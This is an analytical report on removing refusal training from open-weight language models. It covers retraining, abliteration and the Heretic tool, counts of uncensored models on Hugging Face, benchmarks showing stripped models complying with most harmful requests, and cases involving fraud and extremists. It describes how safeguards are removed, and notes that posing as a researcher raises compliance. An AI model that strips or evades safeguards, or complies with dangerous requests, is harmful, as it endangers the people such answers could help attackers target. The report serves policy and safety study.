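# Publishing refusal-removal methods versus publishing ready-to-use safety-stripped models

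## What separates a published method from a tool and a finished model?

A large language model produces text by processing a user's words with billions of learned numbers, called weights. A saved set of weights, or checkpoint, is an ordinary computer file that people can copy. Some developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model, as Anthropic does with Claude. Others, including Meta, Google and Alibaba, publish weights. Models with public weights are called open-weight models, and anyone can download them, run them on their own equipment and alter them.

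Before releasing a model, most large developers give it refusal training, which teaches it to decline requests they judge harmful. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, describes the large workforces that instruct models when and how to refuse. Refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic, so a person who can edit the weights can edit the refusals too. Refusal removal means doing this on purpose, and it produces a safety-stripped model, which its makers usually advertise as "uncensored" or "abliterated".

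Some people publish an account of how refusal removal works, some publish software that does it, and some publish altered models for others to download. Any of these can result in the same model on the same laptop, but they differ in the knowledge, time, money and equipment that the laptop's owner still has to supply. Those remaining requirements are the skill barrier, and much of the argument about blame depends on it.

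### Why a developer cannot recall a downloaded model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to misuse by changing the weights overnight, adding a filter or closing the user's account. The developer of a downloaded model can do none of these things. The file works without an internet connection, so the developer cannot see what people ask of it. Users can leave off any filter that came with the model, because it is a separate program. A corrected version helps only if people choose to install it.

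Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) concluded in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that a developer who publishes weights cannot take them back, even if the model later proves capable of serious misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes risks that spread internationally and irreversibly once weights are released, and safeguards that are relatively easy to remove.

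Some developers now try to make refusals harder to remove before they release a model, either by using training methods meant to resist tampering or by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates the effect of such measures against real attackers as uncertain, and cites research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled the safeguards.

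### From retraining to a single command

Altered models were in circulation before anyone had a good account of how refusal works inside a model. In May 2023 the developer Eric Hartford explained in *Uncensored Models* how he had made several of them by retraining, because "many people are asking me how I did it". To repeat the work, a reader had to rent a server with four data-centre graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic), run it for more than a day, and keep the job going despite a known bug.

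Later that year, Lermen and colleagues retrained the largest version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, which has 70 billion weights, on one GPU for under $200. The original refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the retrained version refused 5. They published the results, the cost and a rough description of the method, but withheld the altered weights, the training data and the exact method.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (June 2024) reported that refusal in 13 open chat models depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Their finding made retraining unnecessary for removing refusal. They put the computing cost of altering a 70-billion-weight model at under $5 and published their research code. Most measures of general ability barely changed, though scores on a truthfulness test fell. Hobbyists took up the approach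 under the name abliteration. Researchers still disagree about whether a single direction fully explains refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews some studies that find several directions involved and others that find one is enough to steer refusal in practice.

By 2024, cost was hardly a barrier. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) estimates that removing refusals took hundreds of GPU hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Volkov altered the smaller Llama 3 model in half an hour on a free online service.

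Applying a published method took expertise. When the engineer Maxime Labonne published an abliteration tutorial with code in June 2024, the German technology site t3n called the procedure quite complex in *Abliteration*. Other developers packaged the technique into code libraries, and by December 2025 Young's *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) had compared four removal tools on sixteen models. Even so, the work required a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of publicly posted models and the applications built on them.

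That month Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that reduced the job to one command. Punto Informatico's *Heretic elimina i limiti di sicurezza dell'AI, perché è pericoloso* quotes the project's page, which tells users they don't need to know how a model works inside, only how to run a command in a terminal, the window for typing instructions to a computer.

In May 2026, the Financial Times used Heretic to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* in The Irish Times. The altered model then answered questions on subjects that the original had refused to discuss. The trial is good evidence that a newsroom can remove a model's guardrails. But it was a single trial, and the article doesn't specify the computer or the size of the model, so it is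 weak evidence of how long a typical attempt takes.

Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice took part in the newspaper's tests, told Michigan Public more broadly that work that once needed a senior data scientist now needs internet access and a $400 laptop. Alice evaluates model safety for developers, so it has some interest in the problem looking large, and a $400 laptop will hold only a small model. Still, it is hard to doubt that the work has become easier, since Heretic's own documentation describes the same ease as a selling point.

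The time needed to remove a model's refusals changed along with the skill required. Volkov counted 20 days between the release of Llama 3 and the first high-quality public version of its 70-billion-weight model without refusals. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Volkov timed a public posting and Weidmann was describing his own work with his own tool. Still, the delay had shrunk from weeks to hours for the person best placed to do the work quickly.

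### What each form leaves the user to do

The table lists the forms by how much work they leave to the user, from most to least. Entries without a source are rough judgements and assume a small or medium-sized model unless otherwise noted.

| Form of publication | Knowledge still needed | Time and money | Equipment | Models covered | Can the publisher withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific finding | Enough research skill to devise the edit and write the code | Days to months of work; Lermen and colleagues spent under $200 | A rented data-centre GPU | Many, if the finding holds | No |
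| Paper with research code | Enough programming to run and adapt unfamiliar code | Hours to days; Arditi and colleagues put computing at under $5 for 70 billion weights | A rented data-centre GPU | Many, after adaptation | The code page, but not copies of it |
| Tutorial | Enough programming to follow steps and repair what breaks | Over a day of computing for Hartford's in 2023, far less for those of 2024 | Four data-centre GPUs in 2023, one or none later | Those that resemble the example | The page, but not copies of it |
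| Automated tool | How to run a command | Minutes to hours; little or no money | An ordinary computer for small models, a large GPU for large ones | Many, including later releases, with uneven results | The project page, but not copies of it |
| Altered checkpoint | How to load a full-size model | A download; no money | A strong GPU, unless the model is small | One | The original posting, but not copies of it |
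| Compressed copy | How to run a command | A download; no money | An ordinary computer | One | The posting, but not copies of it |
| Hosted service | How to type a question | Seconds; a subscription or a small fee | Anything with a browser | Whatever the service offers | Yes, at once |

Some of these steps help people much more than others. Moving from a finding to a paper with code saves a specialist some weeks but does almost nothing for anyone else, who could not use either. Moving from a tutorial to an automated tool makes a much bigger difference, because users no longer need to understand the method and only need to be able to type a command.

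Another steep drop comes after the refusals are gone. A full-size checkpoint is often too big for a home computer, so someone has to compress it by storing each weight less precisely, which reduces the memory it needs. According to Lermen and colleagues, their kind of retraining took some 70 to 80 gigabytes of graphics memory for a 70-billion-weight model at one level of compression, and at least 35 at a stronger one. Compressed models with a tenth as many weights fit on a laptop.

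10a Labs distinguishes producers, who remove a model's refusals, from redistributors, who repackage the result. Its survey found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Repackaging removes no safeguards, but 10a Labs argues that without compressed and mirrored copies, a model is in practice out of reach for application developers at scale.

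The survey's count of applications suggests that, for users with no technical background, redistributors may now remove more of the barrier to using uncensored models than producers do. Of 1,643 public software projects built around these models, 43% had documentation that mentioned Ollama, a registry that installs a compressed model with one command, while 14% pointed to a direct download from Hugging Face. The gap is wide, although mentions are a loose measure of use and a language model sorted the projects without a human check.

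Withdrawal splits the table differently, since only the operator of a hosted service can really end access to what it offers. 10a Labs found that other people repackage each original uncensored model 2.4 times on average, in separate accounts, formats and registries. When a site deletes the original, those copies stay up. (The average hides a lot: a few popular producers account for a large share of the copies, and an obscure model with no copies does disappear when its page does.)

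Much the same is true of tools. According to Punto Informatico, GitHub users had made 836 copies of the Heretic project under their own accounts by February 2026. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu* reports that Weidmann archived the project and ended his work on it on 28 November 2026. He named no successor and left users to decide how it should continue. He died the next day. The loss of his maintenance may matter as new models appear, but people who have the program can keep it.

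### Where the two-way contrast blurs

Debates on this subject usually contrast people who describe a method with people who release a model, but that distinction fits the entries at either end of the table better than those in the middle.

Research papers appear in several rows. Lermen and colleagues published a result but withheld the materials used to produce it. Arditi and colleagues published code, which is a crude tool for anyone able to run it. They also had altered weights, some of which Volkov obtained from them through private correspondence. Young released altered models with a 2026 paper, except for five built on an older version of Google's Gemma. Testing refusal removal produces a safety-stripped model, and publishing that model is a separate decision from describing how it was made. Hartford explained the method and linked to the finished models on the same page.

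Some releases don't fit any row. Volkov describes an add-on file of under 100 megabytes that users could attach to their own copy of Llama 3 to strip its guardrails instantly. The file contains no usable model, so its publisher could accurately say they had not distributed one, but it is about as convenient for the user as a finished checkpoint.

Hosted services can also be hard to separate from downloadable models. Venice.ai, a commercial service that sells access to uncensored models, commissioned one of them from Hartford, who makes the Dolphin models and wrote the 2023 tutorial. By 10a Labs' count, community members then posted 73 repackaged versions on Hugging Face. Venice.ai can shut down its own service at any time, but it can't withdraw those copies.

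A checkpoint leaves its user less to do than a tool does, but a tool has wider reach, which is the largest complication in comparing them. A checkpoint is a single model that becomes outdated as better ones come out. A tool also works on models created after it was written, as Weidmann's 90 minutes with Gemma 4 illustrate.

How much more depends on whether the tool keeps working, and Young's 2026 results are mixed. Young ran Heretic on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release, using the same search effort, and counted how many of 972 harmful requests each altered model still refused. With methods that descend from the single-direction finding, the newer releases' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. With Heretic's newer default method, they ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Each result for the newer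 method comes from one run, and a longer search might remove more refusals. Neither tool authors nor model developers can therefore be sure whether a tool will work on next year's models.

Heretic grew out of the 2024 finding but has partly moved beyond it, since its newer default method does not rely on a single direction. This makes it harder to say how much of what the tool does today comes from that paper.

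A tool still needs somebody to run it. But most people who want an uncensored model never have to run the tool themselves, because somebody else has already done so and posted the result. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) reports that models advertised as uncensored or abliterated appear within days of a major release.

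## What happened to supply when removal was automated?

If most people who want an uncensored model download one that somebody else has altered, a removal tool affects them mainly through the models its users publish. In the four and a half months after the removal tool Heretic was released in November 2025, new altered models appeared on Hugging Face almost four times as fast as before. It is less clear how much of the increase Heretic caused, or how much the extra models mattered to people who only wanted to use one.

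### How 10a Labs counted

The best before-and-after figures come from a survey that 10a Labs published in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese and Japanese, and reviewed everything posted by 15 prolific makers of altered models. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates into original altered models, compressed copies, merges (blends of several models), harmful datasets and false hits. A similar search of GitHub, the main code-sharing site, narrowed 44,705 projects to 1,643 applications. Both searches covered January 2024 to early March 2026.

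The sorting produced 3,471 originals and 8,164 redistributions, an average of 2.4 redistributions per original. Both totals count pages on the site, so weights that a maker posts twice are counted twice.

No human checked GPT-5's decisions, so the error rate is unknown. GPT-5 did reject 30% of the candidates, so it wasn't accepting everything the search terms caught. A steady error rate would distort the totals more than the trend. But the rate could have changed over time, which would distort the trend, since a model with "Heretic" in its name is easier to recognise than one that was quietly retrained.

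### How much of the rise Heretic caused

In the 22 months before Heretic, producers posted about 89 originals a month, and in the 4.5 months after it, about 338. 10a Labs found no Heretic models in October 2025 and 132 in November, 55.5% of that month's originals. In early 2026 the tool's share was still 54%. Such a sudden change is hard to explain without the tool.

The trend just before Heretic also suggests a real effect. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) tracked uncensored models on Hugging Face up to September 2025 and found that their growth was steepest in late 2024 and had recently slowed. Extending that trend by a few months would give far fewer than 338 originals a month.

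But Heretic accounts for only part of the rise. If its share was about 54% throughout, its users posted about 183 originals a month. The remaining 155 came from people who used other methods or didn't name one, and this is still well above the old average of 89. Heretic therefore directly accounts for at most about 183 of the 249 extra models a month, or roughly three-quarters, assuming that none of the models made with it would have been made otherwise.

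Some of its users would have managed without it. By July 2025, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had found 548 abliterated models on Hugging Face, and the descriptions of 180 of them credited one of six publicly available scripts. Those scripts demanded more of the user than Heretic does, but they mean that November 2025 was not a clean switch from handwork to automation. Suppose that a third of the Heretic models would have appeared anyway, made with older scripts. Heretic's share of the increase then falls to about half. (Nobody has measured the real fraction, so the third is only an illustration.)

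The estimate may be too low because many models aren't fully labelled. Across the whole period, 21% of the originals in 10a Labs' data give no indication of the technique used, and another 17% indicate only some form of abliteration. Some of the recent ones may have been made with Heretic, and if enough were, the apparent growth in other methods would shrink or disappear.

The old average of 89 is also a crude baseline, because it doesn't show what the rate was by the autumn of 2025. The closest available estimate of the old trend is November's count of about 106 originals from other or unnamed methods. That is not far above 89, but some of that month's Heretic users may have switched from another method, in which case the underlying rate was higher.

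New base models are probably the most serious rival explanation. Sokhansanj noticed that monthly counts tended to jump after major open-weight releases, and suggested that a shortage of notable releases caused the 2025 slowdown. In 10a Labs' data, models of Chinese origin rose from 1% of new uploads in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, before any one-command tool existed. Alibaba's Qwen family drove most of that rise. A run of attractive releases in the winter of 2025–26 would have given users of every method more models to modify, and the survey cannot separate that effect from Heretic's.

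The number of known producers rose about 65% in the 4.5 months after Heretic's release, from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Because this is a running total that can only go up, it needs more careful interpretation than the monthly rates. Producers had been joining at an average of about 29 a month, which would have added some 130 over that period. About 415 joined, roughly 285 more than at the old pace. These figures count accounts rather than people, and a few individuals may hold several.

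Heretic's users also posted more models each, averaging 4.6, compared with 3.5 for people who worked with TransformerLens, a code library for studying a model's internals, and 2.1 for people who retrained models on data without refusals. About 49% of Heretic's users posted only one model, compared with 69–75% of those who retrained. Heretic's users had at most a few months to post a second model, while users of older methods had up to two years, so the difference is probably larger than it looks.

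One account used Heretic on 72 families of base models in 79 days. Output like that increases the number of altered models faster than it expands what people can do, because a fifth altered version of the same Qwen model adds little for someone who already has four. Heretic probably matters more for new or unpopular base models, which might otherwise have no altered version.

Heretic very likely caused a large part of the rise in originals. Half to three-quarters is a reasonable guess, and the data are too coarse to narrow it.

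### A few accounts do most of the repackaging

The production of altered models is scattered, and 61% of producers in 10a Labs' data posted just one. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of all redistributions and the largest alone making 36%.

The largest account, which describes itself as a team, runs a partly automated conversion service and takes requests on a public page with some 3,000 discussions. The second-largest selects models by searching their descriptions for uncensoring terms. The third belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 6% of them uncensored. A redistributor may therefore be seeking out safety-stripped models or converting nearly everything it finds, but people who download the file get the same thing either way.

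The average of 2.4 copies per original falls to about 1.9 without one producer. Other accounts uploaded about 1,800 copies of that producer's 192 originals, more than nine each. Redistributors seem to have roughly kept up with the surge in new originals in early 2026, when total uploads peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month. Those totals allow for about two copies per original, slightly fewer than over the whole period, though copies often appear some time after the original.

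Sokhansanj found compression labels on 47.5% of uncensored repositories, but those repositories received only 10.1% of downloads. Taken at face value, this means most people were downloading full-size models, which does not fit well with the idea that redistributors are the main route to users.

The 10.1% figure is probably too low. In the same dataset, one account has 21.5% of all downloads, about 9.2 million, and 10a Labs identifies that account as the largest redistributor of compressed copies. Both figures can be right only if many of the account's files lacked a recognisable label or were not compressed. Sokhansanj inferred compression from names and descriptions without opening the files, treated unlabelled models as full-size, and cautions that the results are indicative. Downloads through Ollama's own registry are also missing. The finding is therefore only a weak reason to doubt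 that redistributors matter much.

### Applications began to surge before Heretic existed

Heretic's effect on the number of altered models does not show whether it changed how much people used them. Projects built on these models surged before November 2025, which suggests that a shortage of models had not been holding programmers back. Programmers were creating about 30 such applications a month on GitHub in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025, and 10a Labs dates the acceleration to mid-2025. The growth in uncensored models was, if anything, slowing at that point.

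10a Labs connects the surge to the maturing of Ollama and its one-command installation. Programmers' choice of models fits this explanation. The Dolphin family, which Hartford was making long before Heretic came out, powers 499 of the 1,643 applications, mainly because Ollama offers it by default. Lin and colleagues found something similar among 52 commercial and free websites that ran on uncensored models in 2025. Thousands of newer models were available, but the most common choice, used by 18 of the sites, was built on Llama 2, which Meta had released two years earlier.

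This suggests that in 2025 application builders needed convenient models more than they needed additional ones. A removal tool increases the number of altered models, while packaging lets more people run each one. Once a few good altered models are easy to install, several hundred applications can share them, and another hundred newly altered models add little unless they are clearly better.

Only 109 applications are built on the models of one abliteration specialist, but they hold 4,264 of the roughly 11,600 GitHub stars in the dataset, more than those of any other identified group. Users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, so a count of projects overstates Dolphin's lead if attention is what matters. But the specialist is also the producer whose 192 originals other people repackaged into 1,800 copies, so even here the popular models are ones that others had made easy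 to run.

This evidence doesn't prove that packaging caused the surge. The timing rules out Heretic as the trigger but leaves several other possible causes. One is that AI coding assistants improved a great deal during 2025, which made all kinds of software quicker to write. 10a Labs doesn't compare uncensored applications with those built on ordinary open-weight models, so it's unclear whether the uncensored ones grew unusually fast. It also doesn't say when Ollama matured, or whether the share of new projects mentioning Ollama rose as the surge began. Its figure of 43% of projects mentioning Ollama covers the whole period.

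The method may also bias the result. The researchers found many of the applications by searching for the names of known models, so they were more likely to find projects that use famous models than projects that use obscure ones. Someone who runs Heretic at home and chats with the resulting model leaves no trace on GitHub. And the data end about four months after Heretic's release, which is early to look for software built on its output.

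Heretic could matter more over a longer period. The Dolphin and Llama 2 derivatives will eventually seem too weak to use, and redistributors will need altered versions of newer models to package. If Heretic is used to make those versions, it contributes to applications indirectly, and a test based on when the surge began would not detect that contribution.

There is better reason to think that each step that makes uncensored models easier to use brings in people the previous step left out. Of the applications, 110 mention Telegram, a messaging service where an uncensored model can run as a chatbot. People who use the chatbot need neither a removal tool nor a model file, and may not know that either exists.

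### Why the published counts disagree

Other studies report totals of 3,500 to nearly 12,000 models and 13 million to well over 100 million downloads. These figures differ mostly because the studies counted different things.

Lin and colleagues counted the most models, 11,598. They mapped how some 17,000 models and their training datasets derive from one another, then trained a classifier to pass the label "uncensored" along those links. This method finds models that aren't advertised as uncensored, but it also includes models that never had refusal training to remove, such as the original Mistral 7B. Seven of the ten most-downloaded entries are developers' own releases, from Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI. These seven account for about 73 million downloads, or some 40% of the 179 million total implied by the paper's average per model, so its download figures are weak evidence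 of how often people download safety-stripped models.

Compressed copies make up 74.5% of Lin and colleagues' total. Without them, about 2,950 models remain, which is much closer to the number of originals that 10a Labs found. The finding that copies outnumber everything else by more than two to one looks solid, because both studies reached it using quite different methods.

The same caution applies to the studies' application counts. Lin and colleagues found 229 open-source applications on GitHub by mid-2025, and 10a Labs found 1,643 by March 2026. Part of the gap is growth, but 10a Labs also searched much more broadly and included projects that merely recommend an uncensored model. Lin and colleagues searched only for model names and had two people review the results.

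Sokhansanj's count of 8,608 repositories came from a keyword search that included "roleplay", a word also used for models whose makers wanted better fiction and may not have changed how the models refuse requests. Michigan Public gives a narrower count of models labelled as abliterated, with over 6,000 on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Some of this tenfold rise may reflect wider use of the label. Michigan Public also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those altered by other methods.

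Weidmann's own figures cover only Heretic. He told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times, according to The Irish Times. The monthly rates in 10a Labs' survey imply about 830 Heretic originals by early March. Two more months at the same pace would bring the total to around 1,200, so Weidmann was probably including repackaged copies, unless output grew very quickly that spring. HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, which summarizes a report by the German technology site heise, gives a later figure from Weidmann of more than 100 million downloads on Hugging Face alone.

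| Source | What it counted | Up to | Models | Are compressed copies in the total? | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | July 2025 | 11,598 | Yes, 74.5% of it | About 179 million, from the average per model |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories matching uncensoring or role-play terms | September 2025 | 8,608 | Yes, about half | 43.1 million |
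| 10a Labs | Original altered models posted since January 2024 | Early March 2026 | 3,471 | No, a further 8,164 | Not given |
| Michigan Public | Models labelled as abliterated | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Not stated | Not given |
| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | Models made with Heretic | May 2026 | Over 3,500 | Probably | 13 million |
| Weidmann, in HeadTopics | Models made with Heretic | Late 2026 | Not given | Not stated | Over 100 million |

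### Why downloads are not users

Totals of 43 million or 100 million downloads don't establish that millions of people run uncensored models, because Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a file. Sokhansanj points out that somebody who starts a fresh rented server each morning may download the same model every day. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the use of open models, adds that bots and automated software tests inflate the totals, especially for small models, which most producers of altered models work with. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used internal Hugging Face records with duplicates removed because the public counts are less precise, but the studies of uncensored models had only the public counts.

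Hugging Face's download counts can understate use by as much as they overstate it. A company may download a model once and then serve it to thousands of customers. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic role-play service, Muah.AI, that has more than 14,000 active users and runs on two Dolphin models. In principle, two downloads could have supplied all those users. The counts also exclude people who get a model from Ollama or another site, and a third of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had spread to at least one of five other platforms.

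Downloads are still useful for comparing models. *The ATOM Report* finds that they correlate strongly with other available usage data, so a model with a hundred times the downloads of another is very probably more widely used. By this measure, uncensored models made up a small part of open-weight model use in 2025. All 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's dataset together had about as many downloads as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular ordinary model with 38.4 million.

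That changed during 2026, if Weidmann's later figure is even roughly right. By that figure, Heretic's models alone were downloaded more than twice as many times in a year as Sokhansanj had counted for all uncensored models up to September 2025. No independent count has confirmed the figure, and a cumulative total doesn't show whether the number of users is growing or the same users are downloading each new release.

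## What harm has been traced to safety-stripped models?

To show that publishing a safety-stripped model caused harm, one must establish that the model complies with dangerous requests, that its answers are correct and useful, that people use it for wrongdoing, and that some harm followed which would not have happened otherwise. Even an exact count of the people who run such models would not establish how much harm they do. Public debate often confuses these claims, treating a model's description of an attack as evidence about actual attacks. The evidence on compliance is strong. There is a fair amount of evidence on use, less on whether the answers are correct and useful, and very little on resulting harm.

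### Stripped models comply with most dangerous requests

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Sokhansanj hand-edited requests drafted by a language model instead of using the standard test sets, because the makers of modified models might have trained on those sets. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its judgement of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of a sample of 300.

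The averages understate the change for the more serious requests because some of the 50 requests concern matters that Chinese law restricts, such as threats to social stability, and ordinary models already answer many of those. On requests for harmful instructions, including help with fraud, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Model size made no consistent difference, so a model that fits on a home computer may comply as often as one several times larger.

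This comparison is between a group of 20 models and a group of 5, so it does not track the same models before and after alteration. Lin and colleagues came closer to doing that by testing altered models against the models they derived from. Abliterated models answered 68.0% of harmful prompts, compared with 12.5% for their originals, and retrained models answered 77.6%, compared with 20.6%. Compression changed these rates little, so redistributors' compressed copies answer harmful prompts about as often as the models they repackage.

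Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that counters terrorist activity online, has run the largest test on a single subject. Its October 2026 benchmark ranked 134 models on 627 questions that someone planning an attack might ask, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. The benchmark scored each model out of 100 for how consistently it refused, giving more weight to the gravest subjects. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave a single complete, specific answer about mass casualties. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that every abliterated model failed, and that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97 to about 3 once abliterated. In the organisation's smaller pilot, published in July, two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

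Ordinary models look less secure on the same benchmark than the contrast suggests, since three in five of all the models failed it. CBS News reports that an open-weight model helped more than seven times as often when the testers described themselves as researchers instead of terrorists. A determined person can therefore get a lot of help from a guarded model by lying to it. With the refusals removed, the user doesn't have to lie or keep trying after failed attempts, which probably matters most for people who would otherwise have given up.

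### Whether the answers are any good

Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges in its October report that the refusal benchmark measures what a model outputs, not whether anyone could act on it.

The July pilot did try to measure usefulness, by comparing models' answers with what a competent person could gather from public sources in a similar time. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material. But a model needed only one such answer to be counted, and 25 of the 27 still had their safeguards. The result is therefore better evidence about the knowledge language models contain than about what refusal removal adds.

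Abliteration adds no knowledge, so a small model that gives vague answers about chemistry will still give vague answers afterwards. Retraining, however, can teach a model new material as well as compliance. Lin and colleagues found 454 models trained on datasets containing harmful content, and some companies offer models specialised in attacking computer systems.

Removing refusals can also lower a model's scores on tests of truthfulness. Arditi and colleagues saw this first, and a 2026 check of a popular abliterated Qwen3.5 model found the same pattern. The model's scores on a test of common misconceptions dropped by about six percentage points, while its score on a broad knowledge test dropped by less than one.

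Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for side effects of abliteration on a task unrelated to refusal. Two ordinary models and their abliterated versions were given identical evidence and predicted whether 60 Warsaw-listed shares would rise or fall each week, making 21,600 predictions over 18 weeks. The ordinary models never refused, so any difference within a pair was a side effect. The abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in the Gemma pair and 7.4 in the Qwen pair. They also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own predictions.

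Lost ability doesn't explain the shift, since both Qwen models followed the task's instructions equally well. None of the four models could predict the market. The same person abliterated both modified models, though, so some of the effect may come from that person's method. A bias towards rising shares also doesn't directly imply a bias about anything dangerous. Still, a model that expresses less doubt and repeats more misconceptions is a poor adviser for someone attempting a hazardous procedure. It is hard to measure how much worse it is than the original model, because the original refuses the tasks that would best compare them.

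A user can partly make up for this weakness by combining models. Sokhansanj cites a demonstration in which researchers had an uncensored model write basic malware and then improved it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. They needed the uncensored model only for the first version, which the more capable model would have refused to write.

### What a laboratory trial found, and how soon it dated

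Some of the best evidence on whether AI help improves people's practical ability comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

This result is a reason for caution in inferring harm from the compliance figures. People who had a willing and knowledgeable assistant still had to do the laboratory work themselves, and the assistant apparently didn't help enough to show up in the results. However, a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit, and novices are only one group of concern. The trial is also weak evidence about crimes that consist mainly of text or code, such as fraud using persuasive messages, because they require no laboratory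 work.

The trial's larger limitation is its date. Michigan Public, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, put open-weight models less than a year behind the most advanced closed ones, and CBS News reports that some abliterated models are now only months behind. By late 2026, the best open models were very probably stronger than anything available to the trial's participants. The trial is therefore decent evidence about the stripped models of 2025 but considerably weaker evidence about those people can download now.

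The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with open weights in July 2026. Shortly before the release, British and American government evaluators tested the version running on Moonshot's own servers. It completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Removing refusals would add little in a case like this, because the original model already tried to develop them.

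Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer to run. The strongest open models are not the most accessible ones, though people who warn about "frontier capability on a laptop" tend to conflate the two. But an organisation with a server could run a large stripped model and sell access to people whose own computers couldn't run it.

### What people build with stripped models

Most evidence of use comes from published software. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications it examined (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classified the other 1,232 as ambiguous.

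The 25% figure needs some care because no human checked it and every application had to be labelled either malicious or ambiguous. Even a tool for summarising private documents could not be labelled harmless. The definition of malicious is also broad enough to include some sexual fiction. Only nine projects are dedicated malware generators. Another 257 are cybersecurity tools, which serve both attackers and people who test their own defences.

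Lin and colleagues reviewed 229 GitHub applications by hand and judged 14 of them, about 6%, malicious. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling, and one imitated Hitler. Different definitions and search methods explain part of the gap between 6% and 25%, and the true share under any particular definition could lie outside that range. In both studies, most of the software had no obviously criminal purpose.

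Of the 52 commercial websites that Lin and colleagues traced to uncensored models, 43 offered something the researchers counted as malicious. Most of these offered erotic role-play, which the researchers treat as cybercrime, although much of it is legal between adults in many countries. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

The role-play service Muah.AI is a more serious case. Lin and colleagues cite reports that it carried role-play prompts associated with child sexual abuse. The service bans such prompts and had begun to remove them, but users found wording that evaded the rules. It ran on ready-made Dolphin models, so it relied more on published checkpoints than on any published method. Its more expensive subscriptions also gave access to GPT-4, which suggests that a stripped model was only one way to provide such a product.

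Uncensored models have attracted modest interest on criminal forums. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings on three forums for the names of such models and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced users taught others to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots, often recommending particular models. The search would have missed listings that didn't name a model, so 32 is a minimum.

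The best-known of those commercial chatbots, WormGPT, appeared in July 2023. According to Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, its creator reportedly built it on the open model GPT-J and claimed to have retrained it on material about malware. WormGPT is evidence that criminals will pay for a compliant model. It is also evidence that they could get one without anybody publishing a way to remove refusals, because GPT-J never had refusal training.

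### Cases involving extremists

An application on GitHub may have no users, so individual cases matter even if there are few of them. Michigan Public describes several. In one, a person on a cybercrime forum who wanted AI help with scam calls asked how to get around a model's guardrails, and another user recommended Heretic. This is a rare case in which the removal tool itself, rather than a finished model, appears in a discussion of a crime. It is unknown whether the person used it or defrauded anyone.

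In a pro-ISIS chat room, a participant claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about the explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States. Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) treats this as an allegation, and the participant may have been boasting. Even if the claim is true, it shows only that an extremist asked the question, not that the answer was right or that a plot existed.

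Tech Against Terrorism found that a self-described National Socialist had sold a safety-stripped model as a chatbot for $14.88, a price that contains a neo-Nazi code. The chatbot answered questions about explosives and biological toxins. The organisation found no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using such models, CBS News reports.

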